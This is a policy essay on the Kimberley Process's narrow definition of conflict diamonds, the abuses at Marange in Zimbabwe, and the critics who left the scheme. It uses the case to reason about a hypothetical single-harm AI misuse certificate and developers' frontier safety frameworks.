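# Certifying against a single harm: conflict diamonds, the abuses left out, and a narrow AI misuse certificate

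## What a diamond certificate says, and what an AI misuse certificate would say

The Kimberley Process is an international scheme, in force since 2003, under which governments certify that the rough diamonds they export are not conflict diamonds. The scheme defines these as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against legitimate governments. It covers only that harm, so a stone can carry a valid certificate even if soldiers forced people to dig it up. In Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* (2010), villagers at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, described soldiers forcing people to dig for diamonds under armed guard. Human Rights Watch's *Diamond trade still fuels human suffering* (2018) reports that the scheme has still authorised exports of Zimbabwean diamonds.

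A certificate that covers only one kind of harm is a single-harm certificate. Defenders of the diamond certificate see it as a limited promise that many governments could agree to, while critics object that it gives approval to stones people mined under threat. Anyone who certifies AI models would also have to choose how much to cover. A certificate could cover one misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and no other harms.

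### Why governments built the scheme

In the late 1990s, rebel armies in Sierra Leone and Angola funded their wars partly with diamonds, and the UN Security Council responded with embargoes. In July 2000 it banned imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone unless its government had issued a certificate of origin (United Nations, 2000). Sierra Leone had a tamper-resistant certificate ready about three months later. The certificate included a section in which the importing country confirmed that the goods had arrived, according to *WDC Newsletter 43*, published by the World Diamond Council, the industry's own association.

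Smugglers could evade an embargo on a single country by carrying stones over the border and selling them as the neighbour's. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which wrote the Kimberley scheme into EU law, acknowledges at the start that the sanctions had not kept conflict diamonds out of the legitimate trade or ended the wars. A control that covered the whole trade looked more promising. The southern African producing states had already met to discuss one in May 2000 in Kimberley, the South African town that gave the Process its name.

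That December, the UN General Assembly asked for a "simple and workable" certification scheme. Under its resolution, *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2001), the scheme had to build on national systems and respect the sovereignty of states, without hindering the legitimate trade or unduly burdening smaller producers. Much of the scheme's later narrowness was already present in this resolution. The Assembly considered the vast majority of rough diamonds legitimate, and many poor countries relied on them for part of their income, so it wanted to cut out a small part of the trade without hurting the rest. Ministers adopted the scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Text Strongly Supports "Kimberley Process" Certification Scheme* (2003).

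### One parcel, from the pit to the shop

The Government of Sierra Leone described its procedure in its annual report to the scheme for 2018. A licensed miner enters the stones found in a record book and sells them to a licensed dealer, who sells them to a licensed exporter. Each sale has a receipt, and government monitors inspect the books. The exporter gives 24 hours' notice and brings the parcel to the state diamond office in Freetown, where staff weigh it. The exporter, the government, and an independent valuer hired by the government each value the parcel, and the highest valuation determines the export duty.

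Officials also check the exporter's records, bank statements and tax payments. Since 2015 the scheme's rules have also required the exporter to declare, in whatever form the country prefers, that the stones are not conflict diamonds. A customs officer, the director of precious minerals and the minister (or a stand-in) sign the certificate. Staff seal it in a transparent bag with the box of diamonds, and the bag leaves through Freetown's international airport, the only permitted exit. Sierra Leone issued 138 export certificates that year, for about 742,000 carats worth $157 million.

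The government admits that the start of this chain is its weak part. Some small-scale miners and traders refuse to report what they find, for fear of "financial harassment" from those above them. The monitors are poorly paid and, according to the report, often "compromised". Output from the small diggings is hard to reconcile with exports, whereas the industrial mines keep good records. So when officials seal the bag, they know its weight and value well but know less about which pit the stones came from.

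The Kimberley Process core document, which participants adopted in 2002 and amended in 2013, prescribes one sentence for the certificate, stating that the diamonds in the shipment "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. The certificate must also give a unique number, dates of issue and expiry, the issuing authority, the exporter and importer, the carat weight, the dollar value, the number of parcels and, if all the stones come from one country, the name of that country. It does not have to name the mine or say who guarded it, who dug there or what the diggers earned.

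Suppose the parcel is flown to Antwerp. In 2018, 81 of Sierra Leone's 138 certificates went with parcels to the European Union. Under the EU regulation as adopted in 2002, the stones may enter only with a validated certificate that clearly identifies them, in a tamper-resistant container with unbroken seals. The authority then checks the contents against the certificate. It may open every container or use a risk analysis to choose which ones to open. If everything matches, it confirms the import within ten working days. Otherwise, it detains the shipment.

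*Find answers to the big challenges we face*, the Kimberley Process' page of common questions, explains that researchers have not agreed on a method for telling where a given stone came from, so the scheme relies on administrative controls, with no laboratory test to back up the certificate. In *Beyond consensus*, written after his year as the scheme's chair in 2025, Ahmed Bin Sulayem puts his faith in careful valuation, because inspectors can check the physical parcel against an accurate price on the certificate. That would help to catch a swapped parcel, but not one that carried a false origin from the beginning.

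Many stones leave the trading centre still rough, often after dealers have sorted and mixed them, and each export needs a new certificate. The EU's 2002 rules require the exporter to provide conclusive evidence that the stones entered lawfully, but the authority may accept a signed declaration as that evidence if the exporter belongs to an approved diamond organisation. Trading hubs can also issue "mixed origin" certificates that need not name the countries involved. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, from the Belgian research institute IPIS, objects to this gap.

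These second-hand certificates make up most of the total. The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) reports 98.8 million carats mined in 2025 and 264.1 million exported, or about 2.7 carats exported for each carat mined. The United Arab Emirates issued 48% of the year's 30,583 export certificates and the European Union another 24%. Neither is among the five countries that mined 86% of the carats. Officials who sign certificates in Dubai or Antwerp usually rely on an earlier certificate as evidence.

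Government control ends once a cutter polishes the stone. Polished diamonds need no Kimberley certificate, and the scheme does not certify jewellers. The buyer then depends on the industry's System of Warranties, a chain of statements that sellers print on their invoices. The older wording guaranteed only that the diamonds were conflict-free. The World Diamond Council's *WDC marks UN's International Day of Peace* (2021) announced a new declaration that also refers to guidelines on human rights, labour rights and corruption. The trade magazine JCK reports that dealers must complete an online self-assessment to use it. The industry's promise is now broader than the governments' certificate, but it relies first on what dealers report about themselves.

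### What counts as a conflict diamond

The definition in the core document has an actor, a purpose and a product, and each of them shuts something out.

Conflict diamonds are rough diamonds that a rebel movement or its allies use to finance a war aimed at undermining a legitimate government. If a state's army or police force runs a mine by violence, its diamonds are not conflict diamonds. The definition also excludes diamonds from a gang that makes children dig and spends the proceeds on itself, because the gang is not at war with the state. A rough diamond is one that is unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the first rough shaping), so the certificate requirement would not have applied if a rebel army had polished its stones before selling them.

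The definition also refers to resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly, so the scheme relies on the UN to recognise a conflict, a restriction that popular accounts tend to skip. IPIS counts only two countries whose stones the scheme has officially labelled conflict diamonds since 2003. They are Côte d'Ivoire, for some years before 2010, and the Central African Republic, between 2013 and 2024.

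The drafters considered wider harms. The preamble to the core document mentions "systematic and gross human rights violations", but only those in wars fuelled by conflict diamonds. The General Assembly's resolution of 2000 also recognised a need to deal with diamonds from territories under foreign military occupation. Neither concern became part of the test a parcel has to pass.

### Who decides

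The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the European Union and its members count as one participant, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). They decide by consensus. If they cannot reach it, the chair holds consultations, and the core document provides for no vote. One determined government can therefore block any decision, including a change to the definition of conflict diamonds. The participants again failed to change that definition at their New Delhi meeting in December 2026, as IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports.

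The World Diamond Council, which represents the diamond industry, and a coalition of civil society groups attend as observers. They take part in monitoring and can argue their case, but only governments make decisions.

Governments also check one another. They may send a review mission to a country where they see credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only with that country's consent. Everyone involved is supposed to keep compliance matters strictly confidential. The follow-up can be slow. Sierra Leone complained in its 2018 report that it had still not received the findings three years after a review visit.

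### An AI certificate of the same shape

In a comparable certificate for AI misuse, a named body would state that a given version of a model, running with given safeguards, provides no more than a stated uplift for one misuse. Misuse here means a person deliberately using the system to do harm, which excludes harm from the system's own errors or conduct. Uplift is how much more that person can do towards the harmful goal with the model than with other available tools.

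An AI misuse certificate might state that, with its developer's filters in place, version 4.1 of a model gives someone with an undergraduate science degree no meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, compared with a search engine and a library. Each phrase limits the claim. A claim about a trained virologist, or about a new weapon, would need its own evidence.

AI developers already write thresholds in these terms, and they do not all choose the same ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes several. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns novices with a basic technical background, and it measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a baseline that has no generative AI in it. Microsoft has four risk levels,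 which separate a PhD-level expert from a medium-skilled person and a known threat from a novel one. A model could stay below one company's line and cross another's without any change in the model, so a certificate that gave the verdict and left out the baseline would tell a buyer very little. (How testers measure uplift is a large subject of its own.)

An AI misuse certificate would have limits roughly similar to those of the diamond certificate. A certificate for biological misuse would not cover a fraudster who uses the model to write scam letters, or a model that gives a patient the wrong dose. And removing the safeguards from a downloadable model creates a different product from the one certified, much as cutting a rough diamond does.

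The comparison is weaker on evidence. A Kimberley certificate records that officials followed a procedure, because no test can show whether a stone funded a war. An AI certificate would report test results for the model itself. That is better evidence in principle, but it goes out of date quickly because developers can change a model or its filters at any time, and people find new ways around existing filters.

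As of December 2026, no AI misuse certificate appears to be in general use. The closest equivalent is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release and publish some of their findings, but they do not issue certificates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk.

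Under the frameworks, each developer judges its own model against its own threshold, with varying promises of outside oversight. With a certificate, someone else would make that judgement. The certificate would also be narrower than any of the twelve policies, since even the shortest ones, such as that of the Abu Dhabi company G42, cover both biological threats and cyberattacks.

### Two complaints that people run together

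Critics of the Kimberley Process often make two objections together. IPIS, for example, argues within a page that the scheme has deflected attention from its own weaknesses and discouraged governments from learning from human rights due diligence, a company's continuing duty to find, prevent, reduce and report abuses in its supply chain, and that sellers use the certificate as an ethical seal of approval despite its narrow scope. The title of *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017), by the Canadian campaign group IMPACT, expresses only the second objection.

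The first objection is that action on one harm crowds out action on others by drawing away attention, effort or regulation. The second is that a certificate creates false credibility when people trust it on matters that were not tested. IPIS has long experience of the scheme and gives examples, but it does not measure either effect, and evidence for one would not show whether the other occurs.

False credibility and crowding out can each occur without the other. If every buyer of a diamond ring understood the definition and knew that the certificate did not cover forced labour, the scheme would have no false credibility. Diplomats could still spend twenty years of meetings on rebel finance, and a minister considering a labour bill could still decide that diamonds had already received enough attention. If instead labour inspectors and campaigners carried on exactly as they would have without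 the scheme, and parliaments passed strict due diligence laws on schedule, nothing would be crowded out. A shopper might still pay extra for a "conflict-free" stone that someone dug at gunpoint.

A hospital might buy an AI chatbot because it holds a certificate covering biological misuse, and assume that its medical advice is also sound. The certificate would give the chatbot false credibility even if research on medical errors were better funded than ever. Or a government might assign its few skilled testers to biological weapons and leave nobody to look at fraud, even if every purchaser understood what the certificate covered.

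The remedies also differ. Plainer wording on a label could reduce false credibility, but it would not restore any lost inspectors. The preamble to the 2002 EU regulation warns against treating compliance with the diamond rules as a substitute for compliance with any other EU requirement. That keeps the certificate from displacing existing laws, but it cannot help with laws that were never written, and it does not reach shoppers.

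The two effects can reinforce each other. An official who wrongly believes that the certificate covers forced labour has a reason to spend the inspection budget elsewhere. But to show that this happened, a critic would need evidence of what the official believed and what they would otherwise have done.

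## The case that the diamond scheme is too narrow

In a 2016 statement, Human Rights Watch credited the Kimberley Process with "important progress in curtailing the trade" in conflict diamonds, but objected to its narrow scope. It wanted the scheme to address the full range of human rights abuses connected with diamond production, whether governments, rebel armies or private actors commit them.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the scheme had little independent monitoring and few penalties for breaking the rules, and that its consensus rule lets one government block action against another. It had "no intention of joining" in any capacity, though it backed the groups that attend as observers and push for reform. It wants consumers to know that their stones do not come from situations of grave human rights abuse, which is much more than the governments that met at Interlaken in 2002 had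 promised.

*The Hidden Cost of Jewelry*, Human Rights Watch's 2018 report on how jewellers buy gold and diamonds, calls the definition of conflict diamonds "indefensibly narrow" because it ignores state forces and private security firms. The report adds that the scheme seldom punishes a member. In the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch objected that the scheme "places no direct responsibility on companies".

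Human Rights Watch prefers the kind of human rights due diligence described in the minerals guidance of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under that guidance, a company sets up systems to trace its supplies, looks for risks, acts on those it finds, brings in outside auditors and reports publicly. The guidance covers all minerals from any high-risk area, whether or not there is a war. But it is voluntary, and companies often neglect it. By 2020, Human Rights Watch had concluded that only laws requiring due diligence would change the whole industry, so a wider diamond certificate is only part of what it wants.

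### What falls outside the definition

Human Rights Watch estimates that a million children, and possibly many more, work in small-scale mines worldwide. The figure covers all minerals, and the children it profiles from Ghana and the Philippines were mining gold. It has less evidence on diamonds, but a photographer working for the organisation found a girl at work in a small diamond mine at Sosso Nakombo, in the Central African Republic, in August 2015. Surveys by an independent research group later found that child labour had increased at the country's diamond and gold sites during the Covid-19 pandemic. The scheme had an embargo on the country because of its rebels, but child labour would not have been grounds for one.

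The main case of forced labour in diamond mining is Zimbabwe, where Human Rights Watch found that the military forced people to mine between 2008 and 2014. Violence by state forces and company guards has a longer record. In Angola, human rights activists accused soldiers and private guards of torturing and killing civilians in 2015 to control diamond mining, but the country's diamonds remained certified.

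The environmental case is weaker. Human Rights Watch lists a spill of toxic mine waste in Canada, mercury pollution from small mines, and lead poisoning that killed more than 400 children in Nigeria. The Kimberley rules do leave out environmental damage, but these examples all involve gold mining and give little idea of how much damage diamond mining does.

The definition covers only diamonds that finance rebel movements trying to overthrow governments, so it leaves out even some war finance. IPIS points out that the scheme still certifies diamonds that help pay for Russia's war against Ukraine, and stones traded in the Central African Republic by the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

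### Marange: the army takes the fields

Villagers discovered diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, in June 2006. President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, in effect told the country that anyone could dig. That November the police moved in to stop the rush. According to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009), they instead profited from it, and killed and beat miners. One officer described orders from his superiors to "shoot on sight". By October 2008 more than 35,000 people were mining or buying diamonds there.

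On 27 October 2008 the army launched an operation called Hakudzokwi, or "No Return". For three weeks soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages. Between 1 and 12 November the morgue at Mutare, the nearest city, received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds, and the hospital eventually had to turn trucks away. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed more than 100 people on two research trips in February 2009, puts the death toll at more than 200.

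The army then began to profit from the mining. Inflation had made soldiers' pay nearly worthless, and commanders rotated brigades through Marange so that key units could share in the diamonds. Soldiers organised villagers into syndicates, often by force. When the men in one syndicate decided to stop working, soldiers shot at them, killing one and maiming another. Children described carrying ore for up to 11 hours a day without reward. A local lawyer estimated that as many as 300 children were still working for soldiers in early 2009.

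These abuses did not make Marange's stones conflict diamonds, because state forces committed them. In June 2009 Human Rights Watch asked the scheme to suspend Zimbabwe and widen its definition of conflict diamonds, arguing that the abuses were "as serious as those the Kimberley Process was designed to address".

### Why the scheme did not suspend Zimbabwe

The scheme's review mission visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009 and saw soldiers overseeing civilians as they washed diamond gravel. It also found a gap of 470,084 carats in the 2008 figures, equal to 59% of national production (Golan, 2009, *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*). The investigators suspected large-scale smuggling and held the state responsible because government bodies were taking part.

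The review mission also recorded the violence. The Associated Press obtained the mission's confidential report, and the agency's account appears in the Mail & Guardian's *Diamond watchdog gives Zim time to comply* (2009). Miners told the team that soldiers let them keep only a tenth of the proceeds. Each member of one group had seen between one and seven people killed. Women described being raped repeatedly by officers who held them in custody. The mission recommended that Zimbabwe suspend itself from the scheme, or that the scheme suspend it, for at least six months.

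Monitoring therefore worked well enough at this stage. Even under the narrow definition, the participants already had grounds for suspension, because smuggling and missing certificates break the scheme's minimum standards however the soldiers treated the miners.

Kimberley Process members met in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. Human Rights Watch's *Kimberley Process* (2009) records that Israel and Canada pushed to suspend Zimbabwe, while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia backed Zimbabwe. The Russian delegation argued that "at present there are no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe", which was correct under the scheme's definition. The definition gave Zimbabwe's supporters a respectable argument, but they could block suspension only because it required consensus.

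The definition mattered more in the work plan that the participants agreed on instead. The plan, an annex to the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* of 5 November, has twelve headings covering illegal digging, smuggling, border patrols, records of seized stones, an audit of the stockpile and security. It provided for educating villagers about the dangers of illegal mining but did not require anyone to investigate the killings and rapes or end forced labour. The soldiers were to leave in phases as investors took over the sites, with no final date, and private security companies were to guard the mining areas.

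Under the plan's one strong measure, no parcel could legally leave Marange until a monitor acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the scheme had examined and certified it.

### How the exports came back

The monitor, a South African named Abbey Chikane, made two fact-finding trips in 2010, both organised by the Zimbabwean government. After the first he reported that the two companies then starting to mine, Mbada and Canadile, did not yet meet the scheme's standards. After the second he recommended that the scheme certify Marange's diamonds as conflict-free, and that the army withdraw slowly to avoid chaos.

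Human Rights Watch reached a very different view after more than 30 interviews, the most recent that April and May, though security forces kept its researchers out of the fields. One woman said three different groups of soldiers had made her dig in February alone. A community leader thought the army still controlled perhaps 95% of the area. Human Rights Watch thought Chikane's first report dealt with technical matters, such as security around the mining sites, and passed over the abuses.

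On 25 May, Farai Maguwu, the director of a local research group, had told Chikane about the abuses, the smuggling and the soldiers. Two days later police and intelligence officers came to Maguwu's office. Police then beat and detained his relatives, and on 3 June he gave himself up to protect them. His lawyers said the police planned to charge him with publishing falsehoods to Chikane. Maguwu's group belonged to the scheme's civil society coalition, but by 11 June neither Chikane nor the European Union official who led the scheme's monitoring group had spoken publicly on his behalf.

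Weak monitoring did the most damage here. The scheme depended on one monitor, hosted by the government he was checking, and that government jailed a person who had given him evidence against it. Human Rights Watch (2010) warned that the scheme "risks total irrelevance" if it ignored the abuses.

The participants met again in Tel Aviv in late June 2010 and could not agree on whether to let exports resume. JCK, the trade magazine, reports that the United States, Canada and Australia were among those resisting resumption. The consensus rule had saved Zimbabwe from suspension in 2009, but this time it hurt the country, because its Marange exports were already blocked and needed approval to restart. The civil society coalition called the result the "least bad" outcome, according to the campaign group Global Witness. A consensus rule protects whatever arrangement is already in place, which puts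 the side seeking a change at a disadvantage.

The European Union's *Kimberley Process* (2010) reports that negotiators in St Petersburg agreed in July 2010 how Zimbabwe could make limited exports under the monitor's control. In June 2011, the scheme's Congolese chair circulated a text that allowed exports to go ahead. The US State Department replied that participants had reached no consensus and that exports should not proceed, according to JCK. Civil society groups had already walked out of the June meeting in Kinshasa over the scheme's failure to deal with human rights abuses (Global Witness 2011).

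The blockage ended on 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa. Golan (2011) reports that the participants approved immediate exports from the mines of Mbada and Marange Resources (formerly Canadile) after the United States signalled that it would soften its position. The European Union brokered the deal. Chikane returned as one of two monitors, and the other came from the World Diamond Council. The civil society groups thought the scheme had "effectively given up on Zimbabwe", in the words of Alfred Brownell, a Liberian campaigner quoted by Global Witness. They objected that exports no longer meaningfully depended on the reforms Zimbabwe had promised in 2009, which included removing the army and legalising small-scale mining.

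The consensus rule had let a few governments hold out for two years, but it offered no protection once they gave in. The definition of conflict diamonds made it easier for them to give in, because by then the formal question was whether two companies met the scheme's standards, and those standards did not cover what had happened to the miners.

### Violence with the papers in order

The danger at Marange had begun to come from different people even before the 2011 deal. That August, Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that police and the mining companies' private guards were shooting and beating unlicensed miners and setting dogs on them. Its findings contradicted claims that the areas under company control were relatively free of abuse. The 2009 plan had called for private guards in those areas. Its goal was "trained security personnel", and it included no rule on how the guards should treat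 people.

Global Witness' *An inside job* presents evidence that Zimbabwe's military and its Central Intelligence Organisation had gained control or ownership of companies in the country's diamond fields, while the stones continued to trade freely with Kimberley certificates.

In 2018 villagers protested that state-run companies had looted the mines' revenue. Residents told Human Rights Watch that security forces beat women with batons and fired tear gas, and that three children were hospitalized. Victims said that in 2018 and 2019 guards of the state-owned Zimbabwe Consolidated Diamond Company set dogs on men they accused of illegal mining, and that some of the men died. One miner said that guards had handcuffed him and his colleagues and watched the dogs maul them for 10 to 15 minutes. Miners who gave testimony for Rapaport's *Torture in Zimbabwe* described similar treatment, which most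 blamed on the company's guards and some on police and soldiers.

The accusations have continued. In February 2025 eight Zimbabwean groups said that the company's guards had killed "scores of citizens in cold blood" (Jeffay, 2025, *Zimbabwe Diamond Guards Accused of Killing "Scores of Citizens"*). They named Abel Mutindindi as the latest victim, saying guards had beaten him and set dogs on him while he panned for diamonds that January. A year later Tafadzwa Chamatumba, a 66-year-old miner, died in custody at a police base in the fields. NewsDay's *Artisanal miner murder highlights human rights abuses in Marange* (2026) reports that a leaked police memorandum attributes the killing to a soldier who was interrogating him. No court appears to have tested these allegations.

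These later years are better evidence against narrow scope than the massacre of 2008, because in 2009 the scheme could have suspended Zimbabwe for smuggling without changing its definition. But a licensed company that reports its output and fills in its forms correctly would break no Kimberley rule by letting its guards' dogs loose on a trespasser. Better monitoring or majority voting would not help, since there would be no violation to report or vote on. The scheme could act on the attack only if it widened its definition or added a rule on how producers treat people.

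### What jewellers make of the certificate

Human Rights Watch's 2018 report also examined how 13 jewellery and watch brands used the scheme. Together, the brands took in about $30 billion a year, roughly a tenth of world jewellery sales. Almost all of them required their diamond suppliers to comply with the Kimberley Process. That June, Human Rights Watch wrote that many cited this compliance as evidence that their diamonds were "responsibly sourced", while taking limited action to find forced labour or other abuses.

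None of the 13 companies could trace all its diamonds to the mines they came from. Bulgari required its suppliers to comply with the Kimberley Process but did not trace its diamonds to a mine or country. A buyer who hears "Kimberley compliant" from such a company learns only that some government signed a certificate.

Other companies treated the certificate as a minimum. Tiffany bought no diamonds from Angola or Zimbabwe because of human rights risks, although both countries export with valid certificates. Signet, the world's largest retailer of diamond jewellery, told its suppliers to check for human rights risks and to document the path of every stone of about a third of a carat or more. Both companies have said publicly that the scheme's mandate is too narrow. Even so, Human Rights Watch ranked only Tiffany as "strong" and put no company in the top category.

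The finding has limits, starting with its use of "many" instead of a count. Human Rights Watch chose large, well-known brands from different markets and notes that they do not necessarily represent the industry. Three of the 13 never replied, and much of the evidence comes from companies' own letters and websites. It is good evidence of how jewellers present their diamonds but weaker evidence of how they buy them. Human Rights Watch was also at least as critical of the jewellers' reliance on the Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry body with its own certificate.

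The study also does not show what these companies would have done without the Kimberley Process. Some might have investigated their mines, while others might have done nothing and had no certificate to point to. In 2020, Human Rights Watch found that 11 of the 15 companies it assessed that year had taken some steps to improve their checks since 2018, though the definition of a conflict diamond had not changed. The certificate did not stop those companies from doing more. They might have acted sooner without it, but Human Rights Watch did not make the comparison needed to tell.

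### The charge of concealment

IPIS, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, IMPACT and a Congolese group say in a joint statement that the scheme "does more to conceal problems than to resolve them".

IPIS and its partners argue that the scheme's design leads officials to play down problems and draws attention away from the scheme's own faults. A government both issues the certificates and vouches for them, so admitting that its controls are weak puts its own exports at risk. Because the verdict is either yes or no, a country has little room to report a problem and work on it over several years. Other governments carry out the reviews, and many of them have weaknesses of their own. Companies do not have to undergo independent audits or publish results, so nobody has independent data to check a certificate against.

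In support they cite the scheme's record of labelling only two situations as involving conflict diamonds, which they take to mean that its main activity is confirming the many places where it will not act. The number does show how rarely the definition applies. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because the count would also be low if rebels seldom sold diamonds any more, and the statement itself repeats an estimate that conflict diamonds are now under 1% of the trade. (How much credit the scheme deserves for that is a separate dispute.)

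The scheme's failure to stop conflict diamonds, the one harm it covers, is more damaging. According to IPIS and its partners, the scheme stopped only a handful of shipments from the two embargoed countries, and hundreds of thousands of carats of conflict diamonds entered the world's supply chains anyway.

The Marange case gives some support to the charge of concealment. The public communiqué from Swakopmund focused on illicit trade, while the testimony about rape and killing stayed in a confidential report until a news agency obtained it. But the scheme's investigators had gathered that testimony. Campaigners could also time their reports to the scheme's meetings to reach an audience, and Human Rights Watch released its second Marange report on the day the Tel Aviv meeting opened. In this case, at least, the scheme seems to have drawn attention to the abuses, though it then declined to treat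 them as part of its remit.

Human Rights Watch documents that the definition of a conflict diamond leaves out serious abuses and that jewellers rely on the certificate anyway. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one IPIS makes. It does not prove crowding out, because it does not show that the scheme led anyone to do less about those abuses.

### Why two of the scheme's founders left

Global Witness, which exposed the trade in blood diamonds in 1998 and helped set up the Kimberley Process, resigned as an observer on 5 December 2011, a month after the Kinshasa deal. In the group's announcement, its founding director, Charmian Gooch, said the scheme had failed three tests: it had not dealt with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, had tolerated blatant breaches of the rules by Venezuela, and would not stop diamonds from fuelling corruption and violence in Zimbabwe.

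Only the Zimbabwean case is mainly about scope. The diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire met the existing definition of conflict diamonds, and Venezuela had broken existing rules. Still, Gooch stressed Marange, in Zimbabwe. She wrote that the decision to endorse its exports had turned "an international conflict prevention mechanism into a cynical corporate accreditation scheme". She concluded that voluntary schemes would not work and that governments should write supply chain standards into law.

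The World Diamond Council replied that the scheme "is effective and does have teeth", according to Agence France Presse's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). It said the Kinshasa deal covered only Marange operations that had demonstrated compliance. This did not answer critics who objected to what compliance left out. The council's president, Eli Izhakoff, made a better point when he said that a group which is no longer engaged cannot contribute to the process.

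IMPACT stayed in the scheme six years longer. In 2000, when it was called Partnership Africa Canada, it had published research linking diamonds to the war in Sierra Leone. By 2017 it was asking for a definition of conflict diamonds that covered abuses by governments and private security firms, and for better controls inside producing countries. The plenary in Brisbane that December did not satisfy IMPACT on either point, and the group withdrew on the last day.

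"Consumers have been given a false confidence about where their diamonds come from," IMPACT (2017) told the delegates. It meant that governments' internal controls could not show that a stone was conflict-free even in the narrow sense, a more basic objection than that the certificate covers less than buyers expect. Its own research in 2016 had found diamonds from the Central African Republic reaching the legal trade through Cameroon despite the embargo, according to IMPACT's *Non profit announces departure from conflict diamonds certification scheme* (2017). "There's no meaningful assurance that a diamond is conflict free," its executive director, Joanne Lebert, said in an interview quoted by Sanderson (2018), in *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO*.

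### Too narrow, or too weak?

Ian Smillie, a campaigner who had himself quit the scheme in 2009, thought Global Witness's criticism "99% accurate". He objected only to its calling the scheme outdated, because he thought the problems the scheme was meant to solve were as urgent as ever. "It isn't outdated; it's ineffective," he wrote in *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That*.

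Smillie's examples are problems within the scheme's existing scope, and a longer list of forbidden harms would have made no difference to them. Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had such weak internal controls that, by his account, their governments could not say with confidence where as much as half of their exports came from. In 2006 it became clear that smugglers were taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country. After some argument, the scheme accepted Venezuela's assurance that mining would stop, which he calls a lie.

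Smillie reports eight demands that the civil society coalition made that December, which reflect the same diagnosis. Two would widen the scheme, one by adding respect for human rights to its standards and the other by covering cutting and polishing. Most of the others concern enforcement. The coalition wanted independent monitoring, published reports, graduated penalties, a small professional secretariat and an end to consensus decisions.

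The scheme would also have had to enforce a wider definition through the same procedures. If the definition had covered state violence in 2009, Russia could no longer have answered that Zimbabwe had no conflict diamonds. That would have taken away the best argument of Zimbabwe's supporters and might have put human rights into the work plan. But any one of the governments that refused to suspend Zimbabwe for smuggling could still have refused to suspend it for killing miners, and the monitor would still have travelled as a guest of Zimbabwe's government.

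Human Rights Watch criticizes the scheme's poor monitoring and consensus rule as well as its definition of conflict diamonds. Its case for widening the scheme is strongest for harm done by a lawful producer with accurate paperwork, such as the attacks by company guards at Marange, which perfect enforcement of the present rules would not prevent. The case is weakest for smuggled stones and broken embargoes, where the scheme already has the authority to act but its members have often chosen not to use it.

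## The case for keeping the diamond scheme narrow

In August 2021 Farai Maguwu, the researcher whom Zimbabwean police had jailed eleven years earlier, wrote in Rapaport's magazine about continuing abuses in the Marange fields. The editors added that the Kimberley Process was greenwashing the country's conflict diamonds. Edward Asscher, then president of the World Diamond Council, replied in *Recognizing the Strength of the Kimberley Process but Also Its Limitations* (2021). He did not dispute Maguwu's facts, but he argued that Zimbabwe produced no conflict diamonds because no rebel movement there was using diamonds to pay for a civil war. He wrote that the editors were crediting the scheme with powers it lacked, and he called it "remarkably successful" at its own task.

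Asscher's reply explains why the scheme did nothing about the abuses, but it does not show that governments were right to leave them out. To show that, defenders have to argue that a wider scheme would have achieved less, as several have tried to do.

### A promise that rival governments could make

The scheme needs wide membership to stop smuggling. Members may trade only with other members, but this gives producers a strong reason to join only once most of the market is inside. Fourteen African countries took part from the start, including all the continent's major exporters. In a 2023 article for Good Governance Africa, Christopher Vandome of Chatham House, a London think tank, reports proponents' argument that few producing states would have signed up if the original wording had covered states as well as rebels.

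Nobody can rerun the negotiations to test this argument, but producers have since behaved much as it predicts. Boaz Hirsch, an outgoing chair of the scheme, issued a declaration that the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents producing countries, considered harmful to Zimbabwe. In a statement carried by InsiderZim, the association said the scheme had exceeded its mandate and warned, possibly as a bluff, of "severe negative ramifications" for its members' continued participation.

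Governments also have a plain motive for preferring the narrow promise. A government that certifies that no rebels profited from a parcel is vouching for something it wants anyway, since the rebels are its enemies. To certify that nobody was beaten at the mine, it might have to testify against its own soldiers. Narrow scope therefore suits a scheme in which governments do the certifying. (Critics can draw the opposite lesson, that somebody other than governments should do it.)

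In *Indispensable integrity*, Bin Sulayem calls the scheme's slowness "the price of a sovereign buy-in". The scheme holds together governments that agree on little else, including those of Russia and Ukraine. In New Delhi in December 2026, the participants agreed how to fund the secretariat for the next three years and chose Armenia as chair for 2028, according to IANS. But they could not agree even on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war, the civil society coalition complained to IDEX Online.

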